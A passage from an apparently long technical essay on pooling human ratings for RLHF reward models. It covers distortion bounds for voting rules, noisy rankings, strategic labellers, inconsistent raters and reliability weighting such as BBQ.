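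The case against trimming is that a fixed cutoff can remove an honest minority's ratings along with mistakes and manipulation. If 4% of raters belong to a group that certain outputs insult, and they rate those outputs far below everyone else, a 5% trim will remove those low ratings every time. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions won't change this. Over thousands of outputs, the developer would collect this group's ratings but discard the ones that matter most to them.

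A developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether five scores of −40 are slips or sincere objections, but the number of such scores is a clue. If 1% of all ratings are accidental extremes, an output with 100 raters will get five or more of them only about three times in a thousand. Before deciding whether to discard the scores, the developer can also ask the five raters to rate the output again and explain their reasons, which may reveal a misreading that a second rating alone would miss.

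## What can be guaranteed when the spread of opinion is unknown?

The best number of points to give each place in a ranking depends on how opinions are distributed, which a developer often doesn't know. One option is to assume nothing about the distribution and measure how badly a rule could do. The usual measure is distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006). Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best output's total opinion to that of the output the rule picks, over all rankings and all opinions that fit them. If the distortion is 5, the output the rule picks always has at least a fifth of the best total. The ratio makes sense only if no opinion is negative, so someone has to decide what counts as zero.

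Suppose 99 raters prefer the plain toast to the joke and one prefers the joke. If everyone values their favourite at 1 and the other toast at 0, the plain toast leads by 99 to 1. If the dissenter values the joke at 9,900, the joke's total is 100 times the plain toast's, but the rankings are the same. The dissenter could value the joke at any amount, so majority rule has infinite distortion. Picking the joke wouldn't help, because any of the other 99 could value the plain toast just as extremely.

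A random pick does better by this measure. It chooses the best of m outputs with probability 1/m, so its expected total is at least 1/m of the best and its distortion is at most m. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* shows that without further assumptions, every rule's distortion grows at least in proportion to m. If each output is ranked first by at least one rater, some output has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, and a rater who ranks it first could value it more than all other opinions combined. The random pick is a useful baseline for what follows, because a developer could get any guarantee weaker than m without asking anybody.

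### One point per rater

Most research on distortion also assumes that each rater's opinions sum to one, as if everyone had one point to divide among the outputs. This limits what each place in a rater's ranking can be worth. With five outputs, the limits are as follows.

| Place | Least it can be worth | Most it can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0 | 0.33 |
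| Fourth | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0.2 |

The output a rater ranks first is worth at least that rater's average, 1/m. The output in kth place is worth at most 1/k, because the k − 1 outputs above it are each worth at least as much.

Plurality counts only first places, which are the only places with a guaranteed value. Its winner among m outputs has at least 1/m of the first places, each worth at least 1/m, so its average opinion is at least 1/m². No average can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m². *Voting with Intensive Preferences* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah) gives a slightly tighter version of this argument.

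With five outputs, the exact worst case is a ratio of 13.5 between the best output's average value and the winner's. Output A wins with barely a fifth of the first places, and the raters who put it first value all five outputs at 0.2. Another fifth of the raters give their whole point to B. The remaining three fifths split their point equally between B and whichever of the other three outputs they rank first. B's average is then 0.54 and A's is 0.04. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that if there are fewer raters than outputs, the worst case grows only in proportion to nm, the number of raters times the number of outputs.

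A different set of rankings shows why Borda fails and why no deterministic rule does much better than plurality. Suppose there are 100 raters, and A, B, C and D are each ranked first by 25 of them. All 100 rank E second, and A, B, C and D share the remaining places evenly. E wins under Borda with 75 points to 43.75 for each rival. It also wins under Copeland's rule, which picks the output that wins the most pairwise majorities, because E beats every rival by 75 to 25. But each rater may have given their whole point to their favourite, which would make E worth nothing to anyone, so both rules have infinite distortion.

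Picking A instead is safer, but the raters who favour A may value all five outputs at 0.2 while the other 75 split their points between their favourite and E. A's total is then 5 and E's is 42.5, a ratio of 8.5. The same could happen with B, C or D, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a better ratio on these rankings. With m outputs, this construction gives a ratio of 1 + m(m − 2)/2, and plurality's worst case is 1 + m²/2, so the two are nearly equal for large m. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) attributes the proof of plurality's m² bound to Caragiannis and Procaccia, and reports that later work proved no deterministic rule can achieve a lower order of growth.

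### Lotteries and the harmonic rule

Randomised rules can do better, but their distortion must still grow at least as fast as √m. Suppose there are 100 outputs and ten equal groups of raters, each group with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of these favourites a chance of 10% or less. If the raters who favour that output give it all of their one point, while everyone else splits theirs equally among the 100 outputs, its total is at least 5.7 times the lottery's expected total.

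The harmonic rule comes close to this limit. It gives kth place 1/k points, the most that place can be worth, so an output's score is an upper limit on its total opinion. Half of the time the rule picks an output with probability proportional to its score, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. High-scoring outputs have a good chance of being picked the first way. The uniform pick is as good as the average output in expectation, and a low-scoring output can't be far better than that.

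*Optimal Social Choice Functions* proves that the distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)). For five outputs this bound is 7.2, which is worse than the 5 for a random pick, and it drops below m only with 15 or more outputs. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) introduced a more complex lottery with a bound of 2√m, which grows at the same rate in m as the lower limit.

Rescaled to run from 1 to 0, the harmonic points for five outputs are 1, 0.375, 0.167, 0.063 and 0. They lie between the points that are best on average for exponential opinions and those for Pareto opinions with index 1.5. A developer who drops the lottery and picks the output with the most harmonic points loses the guarantee, because E would win again in the example, with 50 points to 44.6.

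### What happens to raters with intense opinions?

Gkatzelis and colleagues say that making each rater's opinions sum to one puts all raters on the same scale, which they regard as a form of fairness, and makes finite guarantees possible. But it changes what the developer is estimating. Suppose three raters value X at 6 and Y at 4, and a fourth values X at 40 and Y at 60. Y has the higher total, 72 to 58. If we divide each rater's opinions by their sum, X leads 2.2 to 1.8. The fourth rater's opinions, which were ten times as large in total, now count the same as anyone else's. As with standardising ratings, this is a mistake if the fourth rater really has more at stake.

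The assumption also treats strong dislikes as weaker than strong likes. A rater who loves one of five outputs and cares nothing for the rest gives it 1 point and the others 0, a gap of a full point. A rater who finds one output appalling and likes the rest equally gives it 0 and the other four 0.25 each, a gap of only 0.25 points. With m outputs, the largest possible penalty for a single hated output is 1/(m − 1). Plurality therefore does well partly because the assumption already gives last places little weight. If the long tail consists of people whom an answer offends, a guarantee of this kind does little to protect them.

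Another common assumption reverses the ranking of Copeland and plurality. It places raters and outputs in a space, where a rater dislikes an output in proportion to the distance between them. A rater's dislike of two outputs can then differ by at most an amount set by the distance between the outputs. This limit is the same for everyone, so it bounds how strongly a minority can prefer one output to the other. Gkatzelis and colleagues report that Copeland's distortion is then at most 5, close to 3, the best possible for a deterministic rule, while plurality's grows in proportion to m.

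They also construct a rule whose distortion has the best possible order under both assumptions. It discards outputs that very few raters rank first, then gives each remaining output one token for every rater who now ranks it first. Raters then take turns removing one token from their least favorite output that still has any. The last output with a token wins.

### Binomial voting

Instead of making opinions sum to one, Gonczarowski and colleagues assume that they are independent draws from a single unknown distribution between 0 and 1. They then take the worst case over rankings but the average over opinions. Their rule, binomial voting, gives kth place

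C(m, k) + C(m, k + 1) + … + C(m, m)

points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For five outputs, that is 31, 26, 16, 6 and 1, which rescales to the points for two equal camps. Dividing the original points by 2<sup>m</sup> gives the probability that at least k of a rater's m opinions are above the median, in other words that the opinion in kth place is.

If the distribution's median is ν, the winner's expected total is at least ν/2 times what the best rule designed for that distribution would achieve.

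1. An opinion in kth place is at least ν with the probability just described, and otherwise it is at least 0. Its expected value is therefore at least ν times that probability.
2. Each rater's probabilities sum to m/2. The winner has at least an average share, so its probabilities sum to at least n/2 over n raters, and its expected total is at least nν/2.
3. No opinion exceeds 1, so no output's total can exceed n.

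Only the third step uses the upper limit of 1, so the winner's expected average is still at least ν/2 for any distribution without negative opinions. If the mean is finite, a weaker comparison with the best rule also holds. We replace the limit of 1 with e<sub>1</sub>, the expected value of a rater's favourite, and the guaranteed share becomes ν/(2e<sub>1</sub>). For five Pareto opinions with index 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the median ν is 1.59 and e<sub>1</sub> is 8.01, so the guaranteed share is about 10%. This share approaches zero as the upper tail gets heavier. If the lower tail is unbounded, no opinion is low enough to serve as zero, so there is no guarantee.

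Another limitation of the guarantee is that a random pick satisfies it too. The expected average of a random output is the distribution's mean. If no opinion is negative and at least half are ν or more, that mean is at least ν/2. The earlier panel of ten is split over output A, while everyone ranks B second or third. Binomial voting picks B. With the same Pareto opinions, B's expected average is 2.40, compared with 3 for a random pick and 4.70 for A. All three are above the guaranteed 0.79, so the guarantee doesn't help a developer choose among them.

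Gonczarowski and colleagues also prove that plurality achieves at least 1/m of the best rule's expected total, whatever the median is. The plurality winner has at least n/m first-place votes, each worth e<sub>1</sub> on average, and no output can have more than n. The argument requires opinions to have a finite mean but not an upper limit. For five outputs, the guarantee is 20%, which is twice the figure for binomial voting under Pareto opinions but again no better than that for picking an output at random.

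### When rankings are noisy

The infinite distortion of Borda and Copeland relies on raters who rank perfectly. In the example with E, all 100 raters put E, a worthless output, ahead of three others. If they were indifferent between the four outputs that weren't their favourite, we would expect only about a quarter of them to put E second.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that each opinion lies between 0 and 1 and that raters rank outputs according to the Plackett–Luce model. A rater whose opinions of two outputs differ by d ranks the one they value more above the other with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−βd</sup>), where a higher β means less noise. At β = 5, a rater who values one output at 1 and another at 0 ranks the first above the second 99.3% of the time.

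With enough raters, the distortion of both Borda and Copeland is at most

β(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

however many outputs there are. This is about 2.2 at β = 1 and close to β when β is large. The bound is nearly tight, since both rules can have distortion close to β when noise is low. The table compares the earlier worst cases with those under noise for 100 outputs.

| Rule | Perfect rankings, opinions sum to one | Noisy rankings, β = 5 |
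|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5,001 | at least 49 |
| Borda | infinite | at most 5.1 |
| Copeland | infinite | at most 5.1 |
| Random pick | 100 | 100 |

The change comes from the slope of the probability curve, which is at most β/4 when there is noise. With perfect rankings, the curve is a step, so a tiny advantage always wins a comparison. The proof for Borda compares the winner W, whose average opinion is w, with the best output, whose average is b.

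1. Against any rival, W's share of wins is at most βw/4 higher than a worthless output's would be. An output with a low average can't win many more comparisons than a worthless one.
2. The best output must gain a minimum amount. Against a rival with average y, its share of wins is at least c(b − y)/2 higher than a worthless output's, where c = (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>).
3. W won, so it has at least as many wins as the best output. If the rivals' averages are at most b/2 overall, the first two steps give βw/4 ≥ cb/4, so b/w is at most β/c.
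4. If the rivals' averages are higher than that, W still had to win at least half of its comparisons on average. Doing so against strong rivals also requires w to be at least cb/β.

Noise helps plurality much less because similar outputs still split the first-place votes. Suppose 2% of raters value W at 1 and the other 99 outputs at 0, while the remaining 98% value W at 0 and the others at 1. At β = 5, W gets about 1.2% of first-place votes and each of the others gets about 1.0%, so W wins although each of the others has 49 times its average value. This could realistically happen when a slate contains many similar answers sampled from one model. Counting last-place votes as well doesn't fully solve the problem. For the token rule of Gkatzelis and colleagues, Alipour and Goyal prove that distortion can still grow with the logarithm of m.

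The noisy model's guarantees are less useful for short slates. With five outputs and β = 5, Borda's bound of 5.1 is slightly worse than the random pick's 5. Heavy tails also weaken the bound. If opinions run from 0 to 1,000 and the noise stays the same size, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 multiplies β by 1,000, and the bound grows almost in proportion. Noise makes rankings reveal small differences in intensity, since raters who barely prefer an output often rank it lower. But at β = 1, a rater whose opinions of two outputs differ by 5 already orders them correctly 99.3% of the time, so a difference of 500 is almost impossible to distinguish from a difference of 5.

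Alipour and Goyal point out another weakness. Raters in the model respond to differences in value, while distortion measures a ratio. If everyone values two outputs at 0.02 and 0.01, picking the second counts as losing half the value, even though at β = 5 only 51% of raters would rank it lower. Adding 1 to every value would reduce the ratio from 2 to 1.01 without changing how likely each ranking is.

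### What if something is known about the tail?

Worst-case bounds are most useful for showing which rules a developer could badly regret, and under which assumptions. They are a poor way to choose points when the developer knows something about the tail, because a rule with a better guarantee can still perform worse for that tail.

A variant of binomial voting, in which Gonczarowski and colleagues replace the median with another quantile, illustrates this. If a share p of opinions lies below the quantile Q, the winner's expected average is at least (1 − p)Q. For Pareto opinions with index 1.5, this floor is 0.97 at the 10% quantile, 0.79 at the median and 0.46 at the 90% quantile. A developer who wanted the highest floor of these three would choose the 10% quantile, which gives second place 0.999 points and is almost the same as veto. But the best value for second place under these opinions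 is 0.22, and the 90% quantile, which has the lowest floor, comes closest with 0.20.

The generalised rule combines several quantiles, and its points approach the best ones as the number of quantiles grows. For heavy tails, it matters which quantiles the developer knows. With the three quartiles of the same Pareto distribution, second place earns 0.78, more than under Borda, and B wins on the panel of ten. This is because the rule treats every opinion in the top quarter as if it were at the upper quartile, and so ignores how far the tail extends. Adding the 99% quantile, 21.5, reduces the points for second place to 0.53, and A wins. A rough estimate of how strong the top 1% of opinions are is therefore more useful here than accurate knowledge of the middle of the distribution.

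Knowing the distribution approximately isn't always enough to choose a good rule. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that two distributions can differ in an arbitrarily small share of opinions, yet the best rule for one can do arbitrarily badly on the other. Their construction needs very long slates. Borda is safer near the uniform distribution. If the probabilities differ from uniform by at most ε, for ε up to 0.1, it keeps at least 1 − 5ε of the best expected total. This result requires opinions between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, moving 1% of opinions from 10 to 10,000 would barely change the probabilities but would change which opinions dominate the total.

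Partial knowledge helps more when it concerns the gaps between the values one rater gives to different outputs. Kahng, Latifian and Shah keep the sum-to-one assumption but also assume that every rater values their second choice at no more than a fraction α of their first. With m outputs, plurality's distortion then grows only as α²m² + 1, and using plurality doesn't require knowing α. For five outputs and α = 0.2, the worst ratio is 2.9, compared with 13.5 without the added assumption. A developer can therefore defend plurality if they have good reason to believe that raters value their favourites far more than the other outputs. Evidence of a similar gap between least favourites and the other outputs wouldn't strengthen the case for plurality.

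Asking raters directly about intensity can reduce distortion more than changing the aggregation rule. Kahng, Latifian and Shah cite a proof that, with m outputs, asking each rater roughly (log m)² well-chosen questions, each comparing the sizes of two opinions, keeps distortion below a constant that doesn't depend on m. That result also assumes that each rater's opinions sum to one, so the questions reveal how a rater's opinions compare with each other but not how strongly one rater feels compared with another.

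## How do raters differ from voters?

Most pooling rules began as ways of counting votes, but people who rate AI outputs differ from voters in ways that affect which rule is best. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) is an early systematic comparison of elections and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In an election, a fixed group of voters ranks a fixed list of candidates, and the count produces one or more winners. In RLHF, each rater compares a few outputs from an unlimited supply, and the developer wants a reward model that can score any output, including those nobody has rated.

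Halpern and colleagues list three ways ratings have to generalise: from rated outputs to new ones, from selected prompts to new ones, and from the raters to everyone else. They add that a reward model matters only through its effect on the model it is used to train. Strong training can turn a small difference between two scores into a large difference in how often the trained model gives each answer. An error in pooling the ratings can therefore change a model's behaviour even if it would be too small to change the winner of an election.

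### Raters stand in for other people

Voters decide for themselves, so their votes settle the outcome even if turnout is low. A panel of raters usually stands in for a much larger group of users, and its ratings are evidence of what those users would think. The developer can therefore use points suited to a sample and correct the panel's make-up.

Suppose 20 of 100 raters belong to a group that makes up only 4% of users. They value the joke about the groom at −20, the other 80 raters value it at 2, and everyone values the plain toast at 1. The joke's average across the panel is −2.4, so the toast wins. Weighting each group by its share of users raises the joke's average to 0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 20 = 1.12, which beats the toast.

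Weights can also magnify errors. If only one of the 100 raters came from that group, the developer would have to count that person's rating four times, and one mistake with the slider could decide the result.

### Raters follow instructions

Voters may use any standard they like, while developers usually pay raters and tell them what to look for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the developer's judgement to more cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or decide on the public's behalf as a representative sample. Each role implies a different treatment of extreme ratings.

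| What raters provide | A question that fits | A rating far from the others |
|---|---|---|
| More judgements like the developer's own | Which answer fits company policy? | The developer can overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this dosage correct? | Probably an error, unless the rater knows more than the rest |
| Evidence about public opinion | Would your community find this offensive? | Part of what the developer wants to measure |
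| Decisions on the public's behalf | Should the system be able to say this? | Counts as much as any other |

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, is Coyne's example of the first role. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when choosing raters. That makes sense if raters are applying company policy, but Coyne argues that a developer can't consistently treat raters as representatives of the public and also remove them for disagreeing. Such screening can remove a heavy tail of opinions before anyone pools the ratings, and no pooling rule can recover it.

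### Each rater sees only a few outputs

A ballot usually covers every candidate, but a rater often sees only two outputs at a time, so counting wins can be misleading. Suppose the joke wins 80% of its comparisons with the two dull toasts, and the poem wins 60% of its comparisons with the plain toast. A raw count puts the joke ahead of the poem, although the poem faced a better rival. The developer has to choose pairs at random or use a model, such as Bradley-Terry, that adjusts for the strength of each rival. The developer also can't use the best-worst rule when raters see only scattered pairs.

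One comparison per rater also hides how opinions are distributed. If two answers each win half the time, raters may be indifferent, or they may form two camps with strong opposing views. A second, similar comparison from each rater can reveal which. If raters are indifferent, about 50% will choose the same side both times, but if they form two camps and follow their camp's preference 90% of the time, about 82% will. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole mix of rater types. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is.

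### Scores for outputs nobody has rated

If every voter prefers one candidate to another, no standard voting rule puts them in the opposite order, but reward models sometimes do. A reward model scores new outputs using features that many outputs share, so its score for one output depends on its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference, even when that preference is in its training data.

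Suppose a reward model scores toasts by their humour and warmth. Three quarters of raters value humour at 1 per unit and warmth at 2 per unit. The rest dislike both, valuing humour at −2 and warmth at −1. All raters would therefore prefer a toast with one less unit of humour and one more unit of warmth.

The training data contain two pairs of toasts. The toasts in one pair differ by one unit of humour, and those in the other by ten units of warmth. In each pair, 75% of raters choose the funnier or warmer toast. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 75% share corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. The fit therefore assigns 1.10 to each unit of humour and only 0.11 to each unit of warmth, so the swap lowers a toast's score even though every rater would welcome it. Adding a third pair, in which the toasts differ by a tenth of the swap and every rater chooses the one with the change, only moves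 the two weights to 0.84 and 0.11.

The mistake happens because the fit treats the share of people who agree as a measure of how strongly they feel. Developers can look for such mistakes by testing the reward model on pairs where raters were unanimous.

### Do raters have a reason to exaggerate?

Voters sometimes misreport their preferences to get a better result. Dai and Fleisig think this is a less pressing concern with raters, because there are so many outputs and the result is a set of scores instead of a single winner. They cite a study of binary classification in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to have a substantial effect.

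That reassurance doesn't hold for every training method. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who care how the trained model behaves. It proves that under one method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the proof, the labeller does this by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

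Suppose ten raters judge toasts that vary in warmth and in how often they mention fishing. Nine raters value warmth at 1 per unit, the tenth values it at −1, and nobody cares about fishing. Toast P has one unit of warmth and doesn't mention fishing, while toast Q has no warmth and mentions fishing once. If the developer estimates each rater's values separately and averages them, P scores 0.8 and Q scores 0 when everyone answers honestly. The tenth rater prefers Q, and can appear to value fishing at 10 by always choosing the toast that mentions fishing when two toasts are equally warm. This raises Q's score to 1, so Q wins even though its true value to every rater is 0.

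Asking only for pairwise choices doesn't prevent this, because a Bradley-Terry fit assigns an extremely strong preference to a rater who never varies, up to whatever limit the developer sets. Fitting one model to everybody's choices protects better. The tenth rater then raises the share of choices for fishing only from 50% to 55%, which corresponds to a fitted value of 0.20. If the other choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, warmth is worth 0.78, so P still wins.

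Whether raters want to exaggerate depends on why they take part. Volunteers on a site such as Tournesol may care a lot about which videos it recommends. Paid raters may never see the finished model, and have more reason to work quickly or to give the answers they think the developer expects, especially if they could lose the job for disagreeing. Dai and Fleisig suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic raters. Paid raters could therefore understate strong opinions more often than they exaggerate them.

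### Which lies does each rule reward?

Raters have a reason to fake strong opinions if the rule gives those opinions extra weight. If a developer averages ratings on an open-ended scale, a rater can always move the result further by giving a more extreme rating. With rankings, which lies help a rater depends on the rule. The table shows how many points each lie adds to a favourite or takes from a rival when there are five outputs.

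| Points | Favourite from second to first | Rival from fourth to last | Rival from second to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-worst | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom, for the raters' own average | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Cauchy, for quality | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Under the best-worst rule, a rater gains a lot from a small exaggeration, such as ranking a mildly disliked output last. Borda and the Cauchy points make small exaggerations less useful, but they reward a rater more for putting a strong rival last.

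A few lies may be enough to change the winner. In the panel of ten that is split over output A, A wins under the t points by 6.79 to 6.00. If three of the five raters who ranked A fourth ranked it last instead, A would drop to 5.71 and B would win. Their rankings would look the same as those of raters who really think A is the worst.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which also rules out a perfect solution for ordinary elections. It implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one person or always choose between the same two options. If the favourite of the person followed is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while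 another option is worth almost 1 to everybody, the method achieves only about 1/k of what was possible.

The researchers propose a compromise, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), which limits what a labeller can gain from lying. It assumes that each labeller's opinion is a weighted sum of known features.

1. For each labeller, fit a Bradley-Terry model to that person's comparisons alone. This gives an estimated weight for every feature.
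2. Draw a confidence region around each labeller's estimates. More comparisons make it smaller.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across labellers. Repeating this for every combination of weights inside the confidence regions gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the lowest value it has under any of these possible medians, and choose the candidate with the highest score.

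In the fishing example, nine raters have a weight of 0 for fishing and the dishonest rater has a weight of 10. The median is 0, so the lie has no effect. Step 4 is pessimistic to avoid choosing a model that looks good only because there is little data about it.

With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover every model that a lie could lead the developer to choose, not just the best one. If all k labellers are honest, the chosen model's average falls short of the best by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants, logarithms and a measure of coverage. Doubling k requires four times as many comparisons from each labeller to keep the second term the same.

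These guarantees require that the developer can adjust each feature without changing the others. The choice between toasts P and Q doesn't meet this condition, because the toast with more fishing is also less warm. When features change together, a labeller may again gain by lying about one to influence another.

Heavy tails are a further problem because the √(d/k) term relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more labellers join, which needn't happen if opinions are skewed. Like other medians, the method can therefore ignore a small group's sincere objections.

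### Answers without a settled preference

Voters can abstain, but raters often have to answer even when they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes four checks based on survey research. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare answers to different questions about the same value. If a rater answers a repeated question very differently, they may have no opinion. If rewording the question changes their answer, they may be forming a preference on the spot. None of these checks can detect when raters consistently interpret a question in different ways, for example when some take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting.

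In the PRISM dataset, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points, and they classified these cases by hand. These are not the 44 repeats within conversations described earlier.

| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
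| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a statement about leaders of insurrections | 63, 85 |

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, fell into the first group. This is partly a result of the coding, since the researchers counted a case as "no opinion" when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it. It is also unclear how common such cases are. In the paper's main count, 20% of 683 similar pairs differ by 15 points or more, but in a robustness check on a much larger set, 55% do.

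Wording affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Among ratings of equivalent prompts, 17% differed by more than 30 points, although this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

### Does filtering change the verdict?

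Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five annotators per prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't show how 18.6% follows from these counts. If the figure combines both counts, filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the label for fewer than 18.6% of prompts.

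The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those of the less consistent half. According to the abstract, filtering shifts mean ratings by this amount, but if the halves are equal in size and rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

In these two results, inconsistency is the variance of a rater's scores within a harm theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected for the same number of that rater's prompts chosen at random. It doesn't measure whether people changed their answers. A rater who gives 5 to requests for prevention advice and 95 to requests for instructions may look inconsistent, while someone who gives 95 to everything in the theme looks perfectly consistent. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove the raters who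 make the most useful distinctions.

### Could these answers look like a heavy tail?

Answers from people with no opinion can make a distribution look heavy-tailed. Suppose 90% of raters give a polite greeting scores that are normally distributed around 70 with a standard deviation of 8, while the other 10% pick a number between 0 and 100 at random. About 5.4% of scores are then more than 24 points from 70, compared with 0.3% if everyone had a settled opinion. From the histogram alone, a developer might conclude that a few raters feel strongly about greetings and choose a scoring rule that gives more weight to first and last places, which would only amplify the noise.

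Repeat ratings help here too. Someone who really thinks the greeting deserves 10 will usually give a similar score the second time, but a random second answer has only a 25% chance of being within 15 points of 10.

Random answers, like careless errors, mainly change which output wins when they affect some outputs more than others. If everyone with an opinion rates X and Y at 80, but half the raters have no opinion of Y and answer at random, Y's average drops to 65. Rankings don't solve this, because a rater with no preference still has to put something last. A "no preference" option would help, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that "don't know" options change survey results dramatically.

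### Weighting raters by their reliability

Every voter has an equal right to decide, so election officials should not give inattentive voters half a vote. If raters are there to supply evidence, a developer can estimate their reliability and weight their ratings accordingly. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) does this with BBQ, a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates output quality and rater quality together.

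BBQ assumes that rater r makes an informed choice with probability q<sub>r</sub> and otherwise flips a coin. Each output i has a positive skill λ<sub>i</sub>, which is e raised to its usual Bradley-Terry score. The chance that the rater prefers output i to output j is

q<sub>r</sub> × λ<sub>i</sub>/(λ<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>j</sub>) + (1 − q<sub>r</sub>) × 1/2

The developer chooses prior distributions for the skills and qualities. These priors keep the estimates moderate when data are scarce. The algorithm starts with rough guesses, then repeats three steps.

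1. For every choice, calculate the probability γ that it was informed. If the current skills give the chosen output a probability p of winning, then γ = q<sub>r</sub>p / (q<sub>r</sub>p + (1 − q<sub>r</sub>)/2).
2. Set each rater's quality to the average γ of their choices, adjusted for the prior.
3. Update the skills as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, but count each choice as γ of a comparison instead of a whole one.

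Suppose a rater's current quality is 0.8 and the skills give one output a 90% chance of winning. γ is 0.88 if the rater chooses that output and 0.44 if the rater chooses the other, so choosing the other output counts half as much. No round makes the fit worse, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best overall.

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on a new dataset of comparisons between compressed images, with 50 raters who had passed a screening and 62 who had not. In random resamples of all the data, BBQ chose the same best item as on the full dataset 99% of the time, compared with 75% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that does not model rater quality. With only the unscreened raters, the figures were 62% and 24%. These percentages measure only stability, but the images included the original reference, which allowed one check on accuracy. Using only the unscreened raters,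 BBQ ranked the reference first and both competing methods did not.

### When dissent looks like guessing

BBQ treats every choice as either an informed judgement based on the shared ranking or a coin flip, so it cannot represent an attentive rater who sincerely disagrees. Suppose an informed judgement has a 90% chance of favouring the better output in every comparison. Ignoring the prior, a rater who chooses that output 90% of the time gets a quality of 1, one who chooses it 70% of the time gets 0.5, and one who chooses it 50% of the time gets 0. A rater who almost always chooses the other output also gets 0, although their choices are as consistent as anyone's.

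Suppose 60 raters prefer humorous answers, 40 prefer plain ones, and each follows that preference 90% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives humorous answers a 58% chance of winning, which reflects the split. BBQ's best fit assigns the majority a quality of 1 and the minority 0, which raises the chance to 90%.

The minority's lost weight carries over to other subjects. If the same people make a few comparisons between two answers about an illness, 55% of the majority might prefer answer C while 90% of the minority prefer answer D. If everyone counts equally, D wins 63% of the comparisons. Under BBQ, C wins because the minority's taste in humour has taken away its influence over medical answers.

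BBQ also gives less weight to raters who disagree with the consensus on only one subject. Suppose a fifth of comparisons involve jokes about a group the rater belongs to, and the rater never agrees with the consensus on those but agrees 90% of the time on the rest. Their overall agreement is 72%, so their quality is 0.55. Each choice that agrees with the consensus then counts as 0.69 of a comparison, and each dissenting choice counts as only 0.20. If these jokes hurt the rater badly, BBQ gives the least weight to the rater's strongest opinions.

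BBQ's second step raises a rater's estimated quality when they agree with the consensus. Among the unscreened raters, Aczel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between estimated quality and agreement with the final ranking. They take this as a sign that BBQ identifies unreliable people, but the same correlation would appear if the low-quality raters were a sincere minority. The risk of mistaking such a minority for unreliable raters is small for compressed images, where most people can agree on which copy looks closer to the original, and much greater for jokes.

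Developers can reduce the risk by measuring raters' reliability without comparing them to the consensus. They can have raters judge some pairs twice and give less weight to those whose answers change, which reduces the influence of guessers but not of consistent dissenters. A few questions with verifiable answers would also catch people who consistently misread the task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting raters by their own consistency, but it is not yet known whether this produces better reward models.

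## What rule does reward-model training already apply?

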